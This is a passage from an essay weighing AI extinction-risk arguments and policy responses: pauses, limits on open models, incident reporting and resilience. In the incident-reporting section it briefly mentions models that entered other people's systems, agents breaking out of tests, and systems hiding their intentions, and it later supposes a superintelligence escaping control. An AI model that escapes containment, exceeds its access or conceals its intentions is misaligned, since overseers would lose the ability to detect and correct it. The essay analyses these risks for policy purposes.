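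This reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, because the mugger can overcome any amount of doubt by promising more. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses a version of the argument to ask for a pint. Instead of magic, he appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar danger. If we treat extinction as unfathomably bad because it would prevent every future life, they argue, we would always have to make avoiding it everyone's top priority, however weak the evidence. Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the probability isn't tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He adds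 that we don't have to treat the loss as infinite.

Bengio is right that a 5% risk is nothing like the mugger's offer, and neither is 1%, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. But a survey can't establish that the risk is 5%. If it is one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, and the case for making AI the world's top priority would have to count a vast number of people who don't yet exist, which would make it resemble the mugging.

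A version of the problem remains for individual donors even if the risk is 10%. If a billion dollars removes a thousandth of that risk, someone who gives $5,000 has about a one-in-two-billion chance of preventing extinction. But anyone who pays for a small share of a large protective project, such as a search for dangerous asteroids, is in the same position. It makes more sense to ask whether the whole project is worth its cost.

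Thorstad's main objection is that people exaggerate how many future lives are at stake. Bostrom once calculated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 lives to come. On that basis, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that those people will live only if humanity also survives every later danger. If each century carries a risk c of extinction, humanity can expect to survive for

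(1 − c) / c

further centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%.

The value of reducing a one-in-a-million extinction risk from AI depends heavily on how many future lives we assume. If there are 10^16, a billion dollars that removed a thousandth of the risk would save ten million lives in expectation, far more than the same money spent on bed nets. If we instead assume ten billion lives per century, it would save 40 lives in expectation with a 20% risk of extinction in each century, or about 1,000 with a 1% risk. Surprisingly, the more pessimistic people are about humanity's survival, the less they gain, by their own estimates, from averting any one danger. Pessimists can reply that the risk will become tiny once humanity gets through its present troubles, which would restore the huge figures, but this is also a guess.

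If the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 1%, the eight billion people already alive are reason enough to act, without any guess about distant generations, as long as we know something that works. There is also a political reason to leave those generations out. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that gave them overwhelming weight would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose most of its voters' support.

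### Do identifiable victims come first?

Some people object to adding up small risks across billions of people. They think that someone who faces a grave harm has a stronger claim to help than any one person whose risk we could slightly reduce, and that the number of people with weaker claims shouldn't by itself override hers. A measure that removes a thousandth of the risk lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 10,000 if the original risk is 10%, by one in 100,000 if it is 1%, and by one in a billion if it is one in a million.

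The objection is convincing if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and it has some force at 1%, especially against a measure that would do very little. At 10%, everyone is in grave danger, so the billions are asking for more than a little extra safety. Shulman and Thornley estimate that even a 1% chance of dying within a decade is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

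It also matters whether the victims can be identified. Nobody knows which children a bed net will save, or whom police will wrongly arrest next year, so preventing present harm, like preventing a catastrophe, mostly means reducing small risks to many people. People whom AI has already hurt are different because they can seek compensation from those responsible, as Robert Williams could from the people who arrested him. A possible catastrophe in 2035 doesn't cancel such a claim.

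### Deciding without a reliable probability

A government may have so little confidence in the available forecasts of extinction that it would rather not use them to calculate expected harm. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that officials also face uncertainty even when they decide whether to use AI for public decisions, because they may not know all the options or consequences.

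The precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Bengio appeals to precaution because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as intended. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the strong form because precautions carry risks too. If AI might kill people but might also cure their diseases, the principle forbids both building it and stopping it. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

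A government could also compare the worst possible result of each option and choose the least bad. This works well when a cheap measure can remove a terrible possibility, but it ignores how likely each result is, so someone who always followed it would never cross a road. Anyone can also sway the choice by imagining a worse disaster for the option they dislike.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. I think that correction is sensible. If people planned only for the low estimates, they would never put lifeboats on ships, because lifeboats are useless on nearly every voyage. Fist and Khan take a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They doubt that anyone knows how much automated research will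 speed up AI or how dangerous the result will be, but they still think some preparation is justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that superintelligence is safe to build is controversial too, and companies that act on it expose everyone to the consequences. The principle is a good reason to demand evidence for restrictions, but it doesn't show that people must accept the risk until they have that evidence.

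### A pause in development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Since the governments don't trust one another, each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Bengio suggests that special hardware in advanced chips could help, although it would fail if someone found out how to train powerful models with far less computing power.

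Precaution favours a pause, but comparing worst cases is less helpful. The worst result of continuing AI development is a superintelligence nobody can control, and the worst result of pausing is that a less careful group builds the same thing in secret. If both end in extinction, we have to estimate how likely each is.

A pause would do more harm than good if the danger is negligible. AI companies and their investors would lose money, but sick people might be harmed most. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, it would save more lives than were lost to the delay whenever that risk was above 0.125%. If it removed only a hundredth, the risk would have to be above 1.25%. If it helped a more reckless developer take the lead, it could increase deaths at any level of risk.

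In an earlier model, Jones found that people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. *'The AI Dilemma'* extends that model by letting society pause deployment to work on safety and letting the economy grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since people could still have most of the benefits later. The length of the pause matters a great deal, though, because patients who die during it would miss those benefits.

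Present harms would mostly continue during a pause, because the police would still have facial recognition and teenagers would still have chatbots. But a pause could give regulators time to catch up with both, and might slow job losses. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. Governments that aren't convinced could still develop ways to verify an agreement to pause and decide what evidence would make them sign one. They would give up far less by preparing than by pausing if the danger turned out to be small, and would save years if it didn't.

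### Limits on open models

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it or repair every copy when someone finds a new danger. Bengio considers this an important difference from models that companies keep on their own computers. Because a government can reverse a delay but not a release, precautionary and worst-case reasoning both favour some limits on the most capable models. When he wrote, Bengio thought open release might still do more good than harm, but he wanted democratic governments, not chief executives, to decide when that changed.

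Such limits mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers would find it harder to examine the best models, and small companies would have to buy access from large ones. A hospital might want to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records in the building, so a limit meant to prevent catastrophe could weaken privacy. But it could also reduce some present harms, because people can remove a model's safeguards against sexual deepfakes as well as those against weapons.

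Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting AI can itself raise the risk. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent constraint. Researchers everywhere know the main techniques, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, limit access to them and perhaps control what researchers publish. If it relied on these controls and neglected other defences, a single discovery that made training cheaper could leave everyone exposed.

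"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. It points to computer security, where programs that find software flaws have long outperformed unaided humans. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders a lot because defenders had better access to the systems they were protecting. The American government also once tried to restrict encryption, a technology that later made online banking and shopping possible.

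Bengio replies that defenders won't always win, even if most people with powerful AI have good intentions. An engineered disease, for example, could spread before doctors found a treatment. Restrictions that last only a few months could also be valuable if people spend those months preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. Their argument is strong against a government that relies on restriction alone, but much weaker against one that briefly restricts the most dangerous models while building other defences.

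### Reporting incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose that their models had entered other people's systems. A law could require every developer to report such incidents to a regulator, along with serious attacks and deaths that involved its models. Reporting would take staff time and embarrass the companies, and they might have to share secrets with officials. The law could exempt most small companies by applying only to widely used or very capable models.

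If catastrophe turned out to be almost impossible, the reports would have wasted little compared with a pause, and they would still help people whom AI harms now. If the danger were real, they might reveal it in time to act. They could also improve the disputed estimates of risk, because a regulator could see whether agents break out of tests more or less often as developers improve their safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy, and people who favour a pause need the same evidence to persuade others.

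However, reporting alone doesn't stop anything, and a developer would have nothing to report if its system hid its intentions. Reporting is therefore far from enough under the worst-case rule. The definition of an incident also matters. A law that covered only events that could lead to mass deaths would miss every wrongful arrest, while a regulator that received a report of every offensive answer might overlook the one about an escaped agent. Separate categories with different deadlines would avoid much of this conflict.

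### Building resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan favor a policy of resilience. Governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals do. They could also require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and nobody would have to give up a useful product.

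Stronger defences against misuse would be useful across almost the whole range of risk estimates. Even if existential catastrophe is impossible, hospitals would be better protected from criminals, and doctors would be better prepared for the next pandemic. If the risk is 10%, the same defences might keep an attack from becoming a catastrophe. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, although legislators could pass some of it on to companies that sell AI or DNA.

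Resilience is also difficult to organise. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, but making society more resilient requires many separate agencies, hospitals and suppliers to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for doing this well. Defenders also have to prepare for many kinds of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Some people therefore think defences will fail unless governments also keep the most dangerous AI out of attackers' hands.

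The benefits are much less certain if people lose control of a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses its opponents had never considered. Ordinary rules about who may make a decision could help more against a gradual loss of control. If a benefits office had to keep staff who could check and overrule its software, people could appeal against wrong refusals, and the office could still run without AI. But it would have to pay those staff every year to do work that a machine could probably do faster.
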